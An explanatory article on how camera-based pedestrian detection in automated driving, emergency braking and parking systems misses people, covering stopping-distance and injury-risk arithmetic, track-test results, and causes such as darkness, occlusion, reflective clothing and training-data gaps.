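# Missed pedestrians in camera-based automated driving and parking: how the failures cause harm, and how they are tested and reduced

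## How a missed pedestrian becomes a collision

Pedestrian detection is the part of a car's software that finds people on and near the road, mostly from camera images. Carmakers train it on large sets of images. Three kinds of system rely on it. Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (pedestrian AEB) applies the brakes itself when a collision with a person is imminent. Driver assistance and automated driving systems steer and control speed for minutes or hours at a time. Automated parking moves the car at walking pace through places where people are on foot, sometimes with nobody in the driver's seat.

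Any of these systems can miss a pedestrian. A missed detection (also called a miss or a false negative) occurs when a person is present and the system does not report them in time to act. A false positive is a report of a person or obstacle that is not there. Many misses hurt nobody, because the driver brakes or the person has already cleared the lane. Whether a miss causes harm depends a good deal on who else is watching, and then on distances and speeds that can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

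### Who is watching the road

The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to the role the design gives the human. At Level 2, called "driver assistance" here, the car steers and controls speed while a human supervises throughout. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system does the whole driving task while engaged. According to PAVE's handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the person in the driver's seat is driving when driver support features are on, even if they aren't steering or using the pedals, but is not driving when automated driving features are on.

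According to SAE's summary chart (2021), the human's only duty at Level 3 is to drive when the feature requests it, while Level 4 and Level 5 features never require a takeover. But when the software misses a pedestrian, it makes no request because it has not detected the hazard. A human who has stopped watching the road, as Level 3 allows, is therefore little protection against a miss. At Level 4, the system must work without human backup within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light its makers designed it for.

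SAE excludes pedestrian AEB from its levels of driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. The driver remains responsible for watching the road before, during and after the braking, whereas at Levels 3 to 5 avoiding crashes is part of the automated driving system's job. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires pedestrian AEB to operate at any forward speed above 10 km/h and below 73 km/h. That range excludes reversing and most parking manoeuvres. The rule applies to most new cars from September 2029, though in November 2026 NHTSA proposed a delay to 2031.

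The SAE levels define what the driver is supposed to do, but drivers do not always do it. Under SAE's definitions, a person who neglects to watch the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, and concluded that in some circumstances its controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision. It is therefore risky to assume, when assessing a Level 2 system, that the supervising driver will always notice a pedestrian the system misses.

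The same scheme applies to parking, since SAE counts publicly accessible parking areas as part of the road. With ordinary parking assistance, the driver is in the seat with a foot near the brake. With remote parking, the user stands outside holding a phone, and the car may block their view of someone behind it. A Level 4 parking system would have no one watching. Engadget's *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla's remote parking crashes* describes one remote system, Actually Smart Summon, which Tesla owners control from an app over short distances in parking lots and on private property. Because it is a Level 2 feature, the person holding the phone is still responsible for watching. NHTSA closed its inquiry after finding 159 incidents, which it called minor and low-speed.

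### From image to brake

Suppose a man steps off the kerb from behind a parked van and walks at 1.5 m/s towards the middle of a lane in which a car is approaching at 40 km/h. The car's camera takes, say, 20 images a second, and a neural network examines each one. According to Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, the network outputs a rectangular box marking an object's position in the image, a category such as pedestrian, car or truck, and a confidence value for that category.

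The network produces many candidate boxes, most of them worthless, and the software keeps only those whose confidence exceeds a set threshold. Suppose the man scores 0.35 in the first image, with half his body behind the van, then 0.55, then 0.8 once he is in the clear. If the threshold is 0.5, then for the car he does not exist until the second image. (A score of 0.8 need not mean that eight in ten such boxes really contain a person. Developers have to check that against data.)

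The box that a detector draws around a pedestrian in a single image gives no speed or direction, and it may be a false detection that vanishes in the next image. So a tracker links the boxes from successive images into one moving object and estimates its position and speed. Trackers commonly wait for several consistent images before they treat the object as real. If a tracker waits for five more images at 20 images a second, a car at 40 km/h travels 2.8 m during the 0.25 s delay. The estimated distance to the pedestrian can also be wrong, because a single ordinary camera does not measure distance directly. If the software infers it from the size of the box or from where the feet meet the road, a badly drawn box puts the pedestrian at the wrong distance.

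Next the software predicts the man's path and compares it with the car's. It calculates the time to collision, which is the time until impact if neither changes speed or direction, by dividing the distance by the closing speed. At 13.3 m and 40 km/h, this is 1.2 s. That distance is also about the shortest in which such a car can stop, as calculated below. In 1.2 s the man walks 1.8 m, so if he is heading for the middle of a car 1.8 m wide, he is still about 0.9 m to the side of its path. The software has to brake hard before he enters that path, even though he might stop at the edge of the lane.

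The last step is the decision to brake, followed by the short time the brakes take to build up force. NHTSA's standard requires that the car not touch the dummy in the tests, but leaves the timing and force of braking to the manufacturer.

### Where the chain breaks

Any of five failures in this chain can cause the same collision, and each needs a different repair. Several of them occurred in a track experiment. For *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment*, Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang (2022) rented three cars of each of two 2021 models and drove them at 40 mph (64 km/h) towards an inflatable adult dummy that an operator pulled across the lane. They arranged a near miss, so that the car would just miss the dummy even if it never braked.

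The software may never detect the person. In 120 trials in bright sun, Model A displayed no detection, gave no alert and did not brake. This is consistent with a complete miss, but the experimenters could see only the displays and the car's behaviour. The network may instead have detected the person, with a later step discarding the detection. Investigators need the car's internal logs to tell which happened.

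The car may detect the person late. Two of the three Model B cars first displayed the dummy at average distances of roughly 190 to 220 feet. The third, nominally identical, first displayed the dummy when about 100 feet (30 m) closer to it, usually after the dummy had already crossed the middle of the car's path. A car at 40 mph covers that 30 m in 1.7 s. With clear lane markings, the third car's average was 104 feet (32 m). A car at 40 mph needs 29 m to stop with a 0.5 s delay and firm braking, so the average was barely enough, and the distances varied so widely between trials that many must have been too short.

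The software may lose a pedestrian it was already tracking. If he passes behind a lamp post, or his detection score falls below the threshold for a few images against a dark shopfront, the tracker drops him. When he reappears, the tracker treats him as a new object with no history, and the wait for confirmation starts again. An image-by-image log can make such a system look reliable because it detected him in most images, even though it never tracked him long enough for the braking software to act.

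The system may detect a pedestrian but misclassify them or wrongly predict their movement. If it classifies a crouching person as a bag, or someone pushing a bicycle as a vehicle, it will use the wrong assumptions to predict how they move. It may also classify a pedestrian correctly but predict that they will wait at the kerb when they are about to step into the road, so the car can hit them even when detection is perfect.

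Lastly, the software may detect the person and not act. Model B displayed the dummy in 99% of its trials but braked in only about 85%, and one of the three cars braked in around 60%. In three trials, one per car, the car accelerated by itself in front of the dummy. One of these cars displayed the dummy at 219 feet, braked at 171 feet and sped up again at 92 feet. Because the trials were designed as near misses, a car that correctly predicted that the dummy would be clear did not strictly need to brake, but this does not excuse the acceleration. The drivers were also poorly placed to step in, since in 63% of Model B's trials the only sign they got was a silent icon on a screen.

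In all five failures, the harm to the person in the road depends on how much distance is left when the car starts braking. The reasons cameras and networks miss people (darkness, glare, occlusion, gaps in training data) are a separate matter.

### Why not lower the threshold?

If the man scored 0.35 in the first image, the system would have detected him one image sooner with a threshold of 0.3. It would also have reported every shadow, signpost and poster that scored 0.35 as a pedestrian. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives, and raising it does the opposite.

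Lowering the detection threshold can add many needless stops for each extra person found, because people in the car's path are much rarer than other objects. As an invented example, suppose a fleet meets 100 people in its path and a million other things that look faintly human. At a high threshold, the software misses 10 people and brakes for one in 100,000 of the other things, making 10 needless stops. At a lower threshold, it misses 4 people but brakes for one in 10,000 of the other things, making 100 needless stops. The lower threshold finds six more people but adds 90 needless stops, even though the software still brakes for only 0.01% of the harmless objects.

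Needless braking is itself a hazard, mainly to whoever is behind. If two cars at the same speed brake equally hard, the second avoids hitting the first only if the gap between them is at least its speed multiplied by its driver's reaction time. With a reaction time of 1.5 s, that gap is about 17 m at 40 km/h and 42 m at 100 km/h, and many drivers follow more closely. According to Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024), the carmakers' trade association argued against NHTSA's standard on these grounds, warning that cars built to the rule would cause "new incremental rear-end collisions" by braking when following drivers did not expect it.

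NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year inquiry, covering 695,000 Tesla cars, into owners' complaints of sudden slowing while using cruise control or Autopilot. Typical complaints described cars losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the slowing with the accelerator. The agency identified no collisions and judged the demonstrated hazard low, but said that closing the inquiry did not rule out a defect. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with its 2021 move from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

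Reports about Honda's cars were more worrying. In an investigation of CR-V and Accord models, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to needless emergency braking. A second NHTSA investigation, covering the Insight and Passport, lists 3 alleged crashes and 8 injuries. These are allegations, and Honda suggested that some customers may have misunderstood the system. Still, the difference from Tesla's record is plausible, because a false emergency stop can be more than twice as hard as the slowing in the Tesla inquiry. That inquiry concerned slowing by the cruise control, typically at about 3 m/s², and expressly excluded AEB.

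So the carmakers' argument has merit, but it supports a detector that better separates people from shadows at least as much as it supports a higher threshold. NHTSA has not settled the question. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, its November 2026 announcement of the proposed delay, the agency asks for data on false positives and the risks of unexpected braking.

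Designers can ease the trade-off between missed pedestrians and false alarms by matching the car's response to the detector's confidence, for example with a warning or gentle slowing at a medium score and full braking only at a high one. A parking car that stops for a shadow at 5 km/h annoys its owner but endangers hardly anyone, so there is reason to set a much lower threshold for parking than for fast roads. Changing the threshold does not help when the network produces no box for a person.

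### Stopping distance and speed at impact

A car that is going to stop for someone covers ground in two stages. During the delay *t* between first detection and braking, it continues at its full speed *v* and travels *vt*. Then it slows at a steady rate *a*. The brakes must remove the car's kinetic energy, ½*mv*², by applying a force *ma* over the braking distance *s*, so ½*mv*² = *mas*. The mass *m* cancels, leaving *s* = *v*²/(2*a*). Together:

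*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The speed *v* is in metres per second, which is km/h divided by 3.6, so 40 km/h is 11.1 m/s. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, a car at this speed travels 5.6 m before braking and 7.7 m while braking, or 13.3 m in total. At 60 km/h it needs 25.7 m, nearly twice as much, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 40 km/h on a slippery road that allows only 5 m/s², it needs 17.9 m.

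Now let the system first detect the person at a distance *D* shorter than *d*. If *D* is no more than *vt*, the car arrives before the brakes have come on and hits the person at full speed. Otherwise it has *D* − *vt* left for braking, and the speed at impact is:

*v*ᵢ = √(*v*² − 2*a*(*D* − *vt*))

If the car is travelling at 40 km/h and first detects the man at 10 m, it has 4.4 m left when it starts braking and hits him at 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). That is almost two thirds of its initial speed, even though 10 m is three quarters of the distance it needed to stop. Under steady braking, a car loses more speed in each metre than in the one before, so halfway through its braking distance it still has 71% of its initial speed.

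If the car has begun braking before impact, its impact speed can also be calculated from the shortfall, the extra distance it needed to stop: *v*ᵢ = √(2*a* × shortfall), where *a* is the deceleration. A car braking at 8 m/s² that needed one more metre hits at 14 km/h, whatever its initial speed. The rule is useful for judging a detector because it converts small delays into impact speeds. In their petition against the standard, carmakers pointed to NHTSA research on three vehicles in which the timing of brake activation varied by at least 0.15 s at speeds between 16 and 40 km/h. At 40 km/h, a car travels 1.7 m in 0.15 s. A car that would otherwise have stopped just as it reached the man would hit him at nearly 19 km/h if it braked that much later.

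At a parking speed of 5 km/h (1.4 m/s), a car that begins braking after 0.5 s and slows at 4 m/s² stops in 0.9 m. It travels 0.7 m of that before braking begins, so the stopping distance depends much more on the delay than on the strength of the brakes. If the software misses a pedestrian and a remote user takes 1.5 s to notice, react and release the button, the car needs 2.3 m to stop. It travels 2.1 m before it begins to slow, so it hits someone standing 2 m away at the full 5 km/h. A user supervising by phone is therefore a poor substitute for a detector at the distances common between parked cars.

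### What the impact does to the person

Researchers relate impact speed to injury with risk curves fitted to records of real crashes. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck someone aged 16 or over. Because crash databases contain too many severe cases, Monfort and Mueller weighted the sample to match national figures. They graded injuries on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, which rates a casualty by the worst single injury (3 is serious), and also counted deaths. The risk of a serious or fatal injury reached 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h. The risk of death reached 50% at 68 km/h.

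Their formula for serious or fatal injury is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where

*z* = −0.460 + 0.091(*v* − 42.79) + 0.039(*h* − 85.25) − 0.119(*m* − 0.59) + 0.029(*A* − 42.42) + 0.002(*v* − 42.79)(*h* − 85.25)

Here *v* is the impact speed in km/h, *h* is the height of the bonnet's front edge in centimetres, *m* is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and *A* is age in years. The numbers subtracted in the brackets are the sample averages. With every variable except speed set to its average, this formula and the corresponding formula for deaths give the following results for the car that was travelling at 40 km/h, with a 0.5 s delay and 8 m/s² of braking.

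| Distance at first detection | Speed at impact | Risk of serious or fatal injury | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3 m or more | no contact | – | – |
| 12 m | 16 km/h | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 m | 26 km/h | 12% | 0.5% |
| 8 m | 33 km/h | 21% | 1% |
| 5.6 m or less | 40 km/h | 33% | 3% |

Late braking thus greatly reduces the risk of serious injury even when it fails to prevent the collision. Detection at 10 m cuts that risk by nearly two thirds compared with no detection. The low figures in the last column do not apply to faster roads. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), the insurers' institute's own summary of the same research, gives the risk of death as 1% at 20 mph (32 km/h), 19% at 35 mph (56 km/h) and over 80% at 50 mph (80 km/h).

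Age shifts the risk curve considerably. For a 70-year-old hit at 26 km/h, the formula gives a risk of serious or fatal injury of about 23%, against 9% for a 30-year-old. At 40 km/h the risks are 52% and 26%. An older US study, Tefft's *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013), also found that the risk of death varied by age. The average adult's curve would therefore understate the risk from a car that will drive past a care home.

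A vehicle's shape matters mostly at higher speeds. Monfort and Mueller compared the median car in their sample, whose front edge was 75 cm high, with the median pickup truck, whose front edge was 109 cm high. At 24 km/h, the risk of serious or fatal injury was 9% for the car and 11% for the pickup. At 56 km/h, the risks were 52% and 91%. A tall front strikes the torso instead of the legs. Weight matters little, since even a small car vastly outweighs a person. Poveda, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *Effects of Vehicle Speed, Category, and Front-End Design on Full-Body Injury Risks* that more clearance under the vehicle leaves a longer stretch of the lower leg unsupported and bends the shin bone further.

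The decimals in these curves overstate their precision. The speed at which the risk of death reaches 10% is 39 km/h in Tefft, 50 km/h in Monfort and Mueller's newer data, and 56 km/h in a recent German analysis, though the two US estimates converge at higher speeds. With 202 crashes, the effect of vehicle height on deaths was not statistically significant. This uncertainty matters little when comparing two detection distances on the same car, as in the table, but it means the curves can only roughly predict how many people a fleet will kill.

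These injury-risk figures can mislead about how much harm a parking car can do. At 5 km/h the formula gives a risk of serious injury of about 2%, but the curve describes only adults hit by the front of a vehicle. It doesn't cover reversing cars or children, whom Monfort and Mueller excluded because a child's height changes which part of the body a bumper or bonnet meets.

Being run over injures a person differently from being struck, and the injury depends far less on speed. A 2,000 kg car puts about 500 kg on each wheel, and a tyre that rolls onto a chest or head applies that load at 2 km/h just as it does at 20 km/h. A gentle push can knock a small child or a frail adult down in front of the wheels. A tall vehicle adds to the danger because it tends to throw a person forward into its path, whereas a low car would roll them up onto the bonnet.

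The car may also stop detecting a pedestrian after knocking them down. A person lying against the bumper may be below the cameras' view and no longer looks like the upright people in most training images, so the tracker may drop them and the software may treat the path ahead as clear. If the car then keeps moving, it can run over and kill someone whom the first contact would only have bruised. At parking speed, the harm depends less on how fast the car was moving at contact than on whether it stopped immediately and stayed stopped.

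## Why cameras and detection software miss people

The man behind the parked van scored only 0.35 in the first image because the van hid half his body. Occlusion, in which one object hides another from the camera, is a common cause of misses, but there are many others. Some misses occur because the image holds too little information about the person, and others because the person is clearly visible but differs from the people in the network's training data. Looking at the recorded image is a quick way to tell these apart. If a human viewer cannot find the person either, more training is unlikely to help, and the fault lies in the light, the lens or the camera's position.

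The evidence comes from tests on street images and tests on tracks. In the image tests, researchers run published detectors on labelled pictures and measure exact miss rates for particular groups and conditions, but these detectors are research models, not the software in cars on sale. Track tests use production cars, but outsiders can usually observe only whether the car warned the driver and braked.

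### Poor images

In low light, random noise hides faint differences in brightness. A sensor measures brightness by collecting particles of light (photons), and the number it collects varies randomly by about its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons therefore has noise of 1%, while one that collects 100 has noise of 10%, which can exceed the difference in brightness between a dark coat and the road behind it. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs whatever moves. In a thirtieth of a second, someone walking at 1.5 m/s moves 5 cm, nearly half the width of a lower leg.

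*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight research detectors on 8,311 images from four public datasets. The revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports that the detectors missed an average of 19% of adults by day and 38% at night. The day and night images mostly come from different datasets, so lighting may not explain the whole difference.

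Production cars also do worse in the dark, though not all of them. AAA, the American motoring organisation, drove four recent models at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing a track (*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems*, 2025). With the dummy in ordinary clothes, the cars avoided it in 18 of 20 runs by day and in 12 of 20 at night, on low beams and without street lighting. The Toyota Camry avoided it every time, while the Chevrolet Malibu avoided it in all five daytime runs but only one of five at night. In 2019, earlier versions of the same four models hit the dummy in all 16 night runs, so carmakers can evidently improve night performance.

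Glare from the sun or an oncoming headlight can drive a whole patch of pixels to their maximum reading, which erases any outline within the patch. The camera may also shorten its exposure to compensate, which darkens the rest of the image. Little direct evidence links glare to missed pedestrians. Cummings and colleagues noted that formal research on sun glare and driver assistance is limited, and the error rate of up to 16% that they cited from another study is for false positives. Glare is also a poor explanation for the results of their Model A, which displayed no detection in 120 trials. They ran all of those trials with the sun more than 40 degrees above the horizon, probably outside the camera's view.

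Fog and dust scatter light between the person and the camera, so contrast falls exponentially with distance. If visibility *V* is the distance at which 5% of the original contrast survives, the share left at distance *d* is about e^(−3*d*/*V*). In fog with 100 m visibility, a pedestrian keeps 47% of their contrast at 25 m and 22% at 50 m. At night, the car's headlights reduce contrast further by lighting up the fog in front of the lens.

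Raindrops on the lens or windscreen bend light and smear parts of the image. Li and colleagues found average miss rates for adults of 18% in dry weather and 29% in rain, and suggested droplets as the reason. The increase came from the four detectors designed specifically for pedestrians. The miss rates of the four general-purpose detectors hardly changed on the same adults, but rose from 3–7% to 8–22% on a smaller group from one dataset. The study had only 277 rainy images, so the effect of rain remains uncertain. Mud, salt or a fingerprint is worse than rain in that it covers the same part of every image until someone cleans it off, so it can hide a person throughout the car's approach. The car needs a separate function to detect the blockage.

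Some people never appear in the image. Suppose a camera sits behind the windscreen, 1.3 m above the road, and the front edge of the bonnet is 0.75 m high and 1.6 m ahead of it. The bonnet then hides the first 2.2 m of road in front of the car. One metre ahead of the car, it hides everything lower than 40 cm, including a person lying down. If the camera has a 65-degree horizontal field of view, it also misses anyone 5 m ahead and more than 3.2 m to the side, where people often stand when a car turns at a junction. Parking systems add cameras in the bumpers and mirrors. An assessor should draw each camera's coverage on a plan of the car and look for gaps at the corners.

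### Hidden, distant and crowded people

The effect of occlusion depends on which part of the body is hidden. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight research detectors on nearly 195,000 pedestrians photographed in European cities, with 17 points labelled on each body. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 21 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12 points higher for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 5 points higher for an eye, an ear or the nose.

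The detectors performed worse when a person's lower joints were out of view. This is a problem for people stepping out between parked cars, because a parked car hides the legs and leaves the head and shoulders showing. Part of the drop may have other causes, since someone with hidden ankles often has hidden knees and hips too. But the detectors differed so much that dependence on legs can't be inevitable. Cascade R-CNN, the most robust, lost about 6 points when a lower joint was out of view, while two general-purpose YOLOv12 detectors lost about 31.

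A distant person occupies few pixels in a camera image. In an ordinary camera's image, a person of height *H* at distance *Z* is about *fH*/*Z* pixels tall, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. For an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 65-degree field of view, *f* is about 1,500, so a 1.7 m adult is 102 pixels tall at 25 m and 51 at 50 m. With the half-second delay and firm braking assumed earlier, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs 62 m to stop. At that distance, a 1.1 m child is only 27 pixels tall. Li and colleagues excluded everyone under 50 pixels, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues everyone under about 60, so their miss rates don't show how well the software detects people at that range.

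In crowds, a detector can lose someone after finding them. A network usually produces several overlapping boxes for each person, and a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it too much. Engineers measure the overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two people have same-sized boxes offset sideways by a quarter of their width, the overlap is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. A rule that deletes anything above 0.5 will then remove one of the two people. The car will normally brake for the other one, but if that person stays at the kerb and the deleted one walks on, the tracker has no earlier detections of the person now in the road.

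The effect of low contrast is less clear. Li and colleagues sorted their images into three levels of contrast and found no consistent pattern, except among people they had labelled for skin tone. For that group, miss rates fell from about 44% at the lowest level to 27% at the highest. But they measured contrast across the whole image, so a street with a bright sky and a dark road has high contrast even if a pedestrian's coat matches the wall behind. For an investigation, the useful measurement is the contrast between the person and their immediate background.

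### Gaps in the training data

A network learns to detect people by adjusting its internal numbers until its boxes match those that human labellers drew on the training images. Common appearances shape those numbers far more than rare ones. The result of a gap is often a weak score and not a complete blank. With the threshold at zero, Khoshkdahan and colleagues' detectors missed about 7% of pedestrians on average, against 22% at 0.25, so most of the people missed at 0.25 did have a box. (Some of those boxes will have matched by luck, since at zero every candidate counts.)

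Posture and viewing angle affect detection. In the same study, people seen from the side had a miss rate 3 percentage points higher than people facing the camera and 6 points higher than people with their backs to it. Pedestrians crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to its camera. People with their legs straight and close together, as when waiting at a kerb, had a miss rate 7 points higher than people in a walking pose. These differences persisted when Khoshkdahan and colleagues excluded small, distant figures.

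Rarity does not explain all of this. Three quarters of the pedestrians in the dataset had straight arms, yet the detectors missed them more often than people with bent elbows, who are typically holding a phone, carrying something or pushing a cart. Perhaps an upright figure with arms and legs together looks too much like a post. Carrying a small object does not in itself seem to make a person harder to detect. Large objects that change a person's outline, such as umbrellas, may well do so, but the study did not examine them separately.

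Ordinary street footage contains few people in unusual poses. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2017) therefore used web searches for terms such as "pedestrian fall" to collect 951 usable images of people tripping, children running in the road and similar scenes. For parking, *PPD* (2023), a dataset of images from very wide-angle (fisheye) cameras, includes sitting, squatting and bending people as well as standing ones. Someone loading a boot or picking up a dropped key bends or squats in this way, close to a car that is about to move. An assessor should ask how many examples of each posture the supplier used in training and how many it kept back for testing.

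Training data can lack certain conditions, such as darkness, as well as certain groups of people. Li and colleagues found that four detectors designed for pedestrians lost between 22 and 39 points on adults at night, while four general-purpose detectors lost only 2 to 7. One general-purpose detector, Faster R-CNN, still found 93% of adults at night, so most of those the pedestrian detectors missed must have been detectable in the images. A likely reason for the larger drop is that at least three of the pedestrian detectors were trained on CityPersons, a dataset of daytime scenes, though Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. The same could happen to a production system that a carmaker trains in sunny, dry cities and sells somewhere with long, dark winters.

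Apart from these accidental gaps, people can deliberately design visual patterns that cause a detector to overlook a person.

### People lying on the road

Someone may be lying on the road because of a heart attack, a stroke, alcohol or an earlier collision. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Detecting Pedestrians Lying on the Road* (Barua and Hitosugi, 2026) cites Japanese police data in which 33% of collisions with people lying on the road were fatal, more than twice the rate for upright pedestrians. The paper also notes that neither Euro NCAP nor JNCAP, the European and Japanese new-car safety rating programmes, requires cars to detect people in this position. A car can therefore get a top rating without any evidence that it would stop for someone lying on the road.

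Several causes of misses coincide when a person is lying down, starting with shape. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) describes images recorded in orchards for farm vehicles, with mannequins staged as people falling and lying between the trees. The mannequins' bounding boxes were wider than they were tall, unlike those of nearly every pedestrian in a street dataset, and long grass hid them more than it hid people standing. A lying person is also small in the image. With the camera described above, a standing adult 20 m away is 128 pixels tall, but someone lying at that distance with their feet towards the car is only about 25 pixels tall.

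At night, a person on the ground looks much like debris to both cameras and radar. The filtering that keeps a car from braking for every flattened box or plastic bag may therefore discard the person too.

The rate at which production cars miss people lying down is unknown. Barua and Hitosugi give a detection rate of 21% at night, against 95% for standing pedestrians, and present the lower figure as that of standard driver assistance. But it comes from a simulation using MobileNet-SSD v2, a small research network working from ordinary camera images, and over a third of the examples with a person on the ground were synthetic. Two other networks, retrained for the task, found 35% and 52% of the people from the same kind of image. Training therefore probably accounts for part of the problem, but even the better network missed nearly half of the people, and detecting them may require other sensors.

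### Reflective clothing

Reflective strips make a pedestrian much easier for a driver to recognise at night. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) of IIHS tested whether the strips also help automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems recognise pedestrians. They drove three 2023 production cars, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night. All three AEB systems use cameras, and two also use radar. Without braking, each car would have hit the mannequin at a point a quarter of the way across the car's front.

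The mannequin crossed from either the near or the far side. It wore black clothes, white clothes, black trousers with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with 3 cm reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Light towers set the crosswalk's average illuminance at 0, 10 or 20 lux; US federal guidance recommends 20 lux. Kidd and Spivey used low beams except in extra trials with high beams, black clothes and no other light.

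They ran 167 trials, and the car hit the mannequin in 59% of them. The Honda hit it in 84% of its 55 trials, the Mazda in 88% of 59 and the Subaru in 2% of 53, which was a single collision. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before impact, where 100% means that the car avoided the mannequin. The Subaru's average was 100% in every combination except strips at 10 lux, where it was 82%. The other two cars did much worse:

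| Clothing | Honda, unlit road | Honda, 10 lux | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, unlit road | Mazda, 10 lux | Mazda, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 9% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black, with high beams | 40% | – | – | 68% | – | – |
| White | 0% | 95% | 62% | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The row for strips is the most striking. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for a mannequin in black but did not slow at all when the same clothes had strips on them. Each figure rests on six trials at most, and Kidd and Spivey ran no statistical tests, so small differences mean little. For instance, it is hard to believe that the Honda really copes better with white clothes at 10 lux than at 20. But the result for strips is too consistent to dismiss, because neither car slowed in any trial with them,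 at any light level.

Reflective strips help drivers because people can recognise a walker from a few points of light moving at the wrists, knees and ankles, an ability psychologists call biological motion perception. The strips may confuse a car because a detector that processes one image at a time has no movement to work with. It receives separate bright bars against a dark background, and Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered "a segmented form rather than a complete human form". Alternatively, the strips may have overloaded the camera by reflecting headlight beams straight back towards the car. But brightness alone does not explain the Mazda's results, because with little or no road lighting it slowed more for the reflective jacket than for plain black clothing.

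No one established why the two cars failed. Kidd and Spivey could measure only the cars' behaviour, so the failure may have occurred after detection. Kidd told Streetsblog USA (*Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People*) that he could not explain why the two cars struggled. Honda said it would analyse the results, and Mazda said its engineers were already using them. At least one of the two cars must have had radar, so radar did not prevent the failure either.

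Road workers wear their strips on bright orange or yellow fabric, which might restore the human outline. AAA also tested its dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, made to the US standard for roadside work. By day the outfit did no harm. At night it seemed to help two of the cars. The Malibu avoided the dummy in three of five runs, compared with one in ordinary clothes, and the Tesla Model 3 avoided it in five, compared with four. The Camry avoided it every time in both outfits. The Honda Accord had avoided the dummy in ordinary clothes twice and slowed for it once more, but it gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five runs with the worker's outfit. The clothing is therefore a hazard for particular systems, and an assessor has to test each one. Kidd advises pedestrians to keep wearing reflective strips, because drivers still provide most of the protection.

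### Unequal detection by age, skin tone and disability

Pedestrian detectors perform worse on children than on adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported this for the detectors of its time, and Li and colleagues confirmed it with modern networks. Two people labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and a third settled disagreements, giving 591 children and 19,524 adults. On average, the eight detectors missed 44% of the children and 24% of the adults. The difference was significant overall for all eight detectors, and for 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

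Even accurate detectors missed children more often than adults. Faster R-CNN missed 5% of adults and 26% of children. At night, the eight detectors missed an average of 63% of children, though the main night dataset includes only 68 children.

Li and colleagues think size is a large part of why detectors miss children more often than adults, because children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes. That is plausible, but they did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, which would show whether factors other than size contribute. A shortage of children in the training data could produce the same gap. The cause matters to developers because a sharper camera would help with small size, while more images of children would help with a shortage in the training data.

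In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned people, and put this finding in their paper's title. The revised version replaced that result with average miss rates of 29.7% for dark-skinned people and 30.2% for light-skinned people, a difference of 0.4 points that is not statistically significant. Three of the eight detectors had significant gaps, of 2 to 4 points, but all three missed light-skinned people more often.

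Skin tone may still affect detection despite the revised result. All the labels come from one dataset, BDD100k, with 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned pedestrians. Based on the published percentages, only about 120 of the dark-skinned people appeared in night images, too few to rule out a gap of several points in either direction. An earlier study cited by Khoshkdahan and colleagues found slightly lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. Li and colleagues also found that miss rates were equal for men and women by day, but were 33% for men and 37% for women at night.

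All these figures come from research detectors tested on single images of people at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden. A production system with a tracker has many chances to detect the same child, so its gap could be smaller. It could also be larger, because children in traffic are often further away or behind parked cars. The carmaker can measure the gap by labelling the people in its own test images by age.

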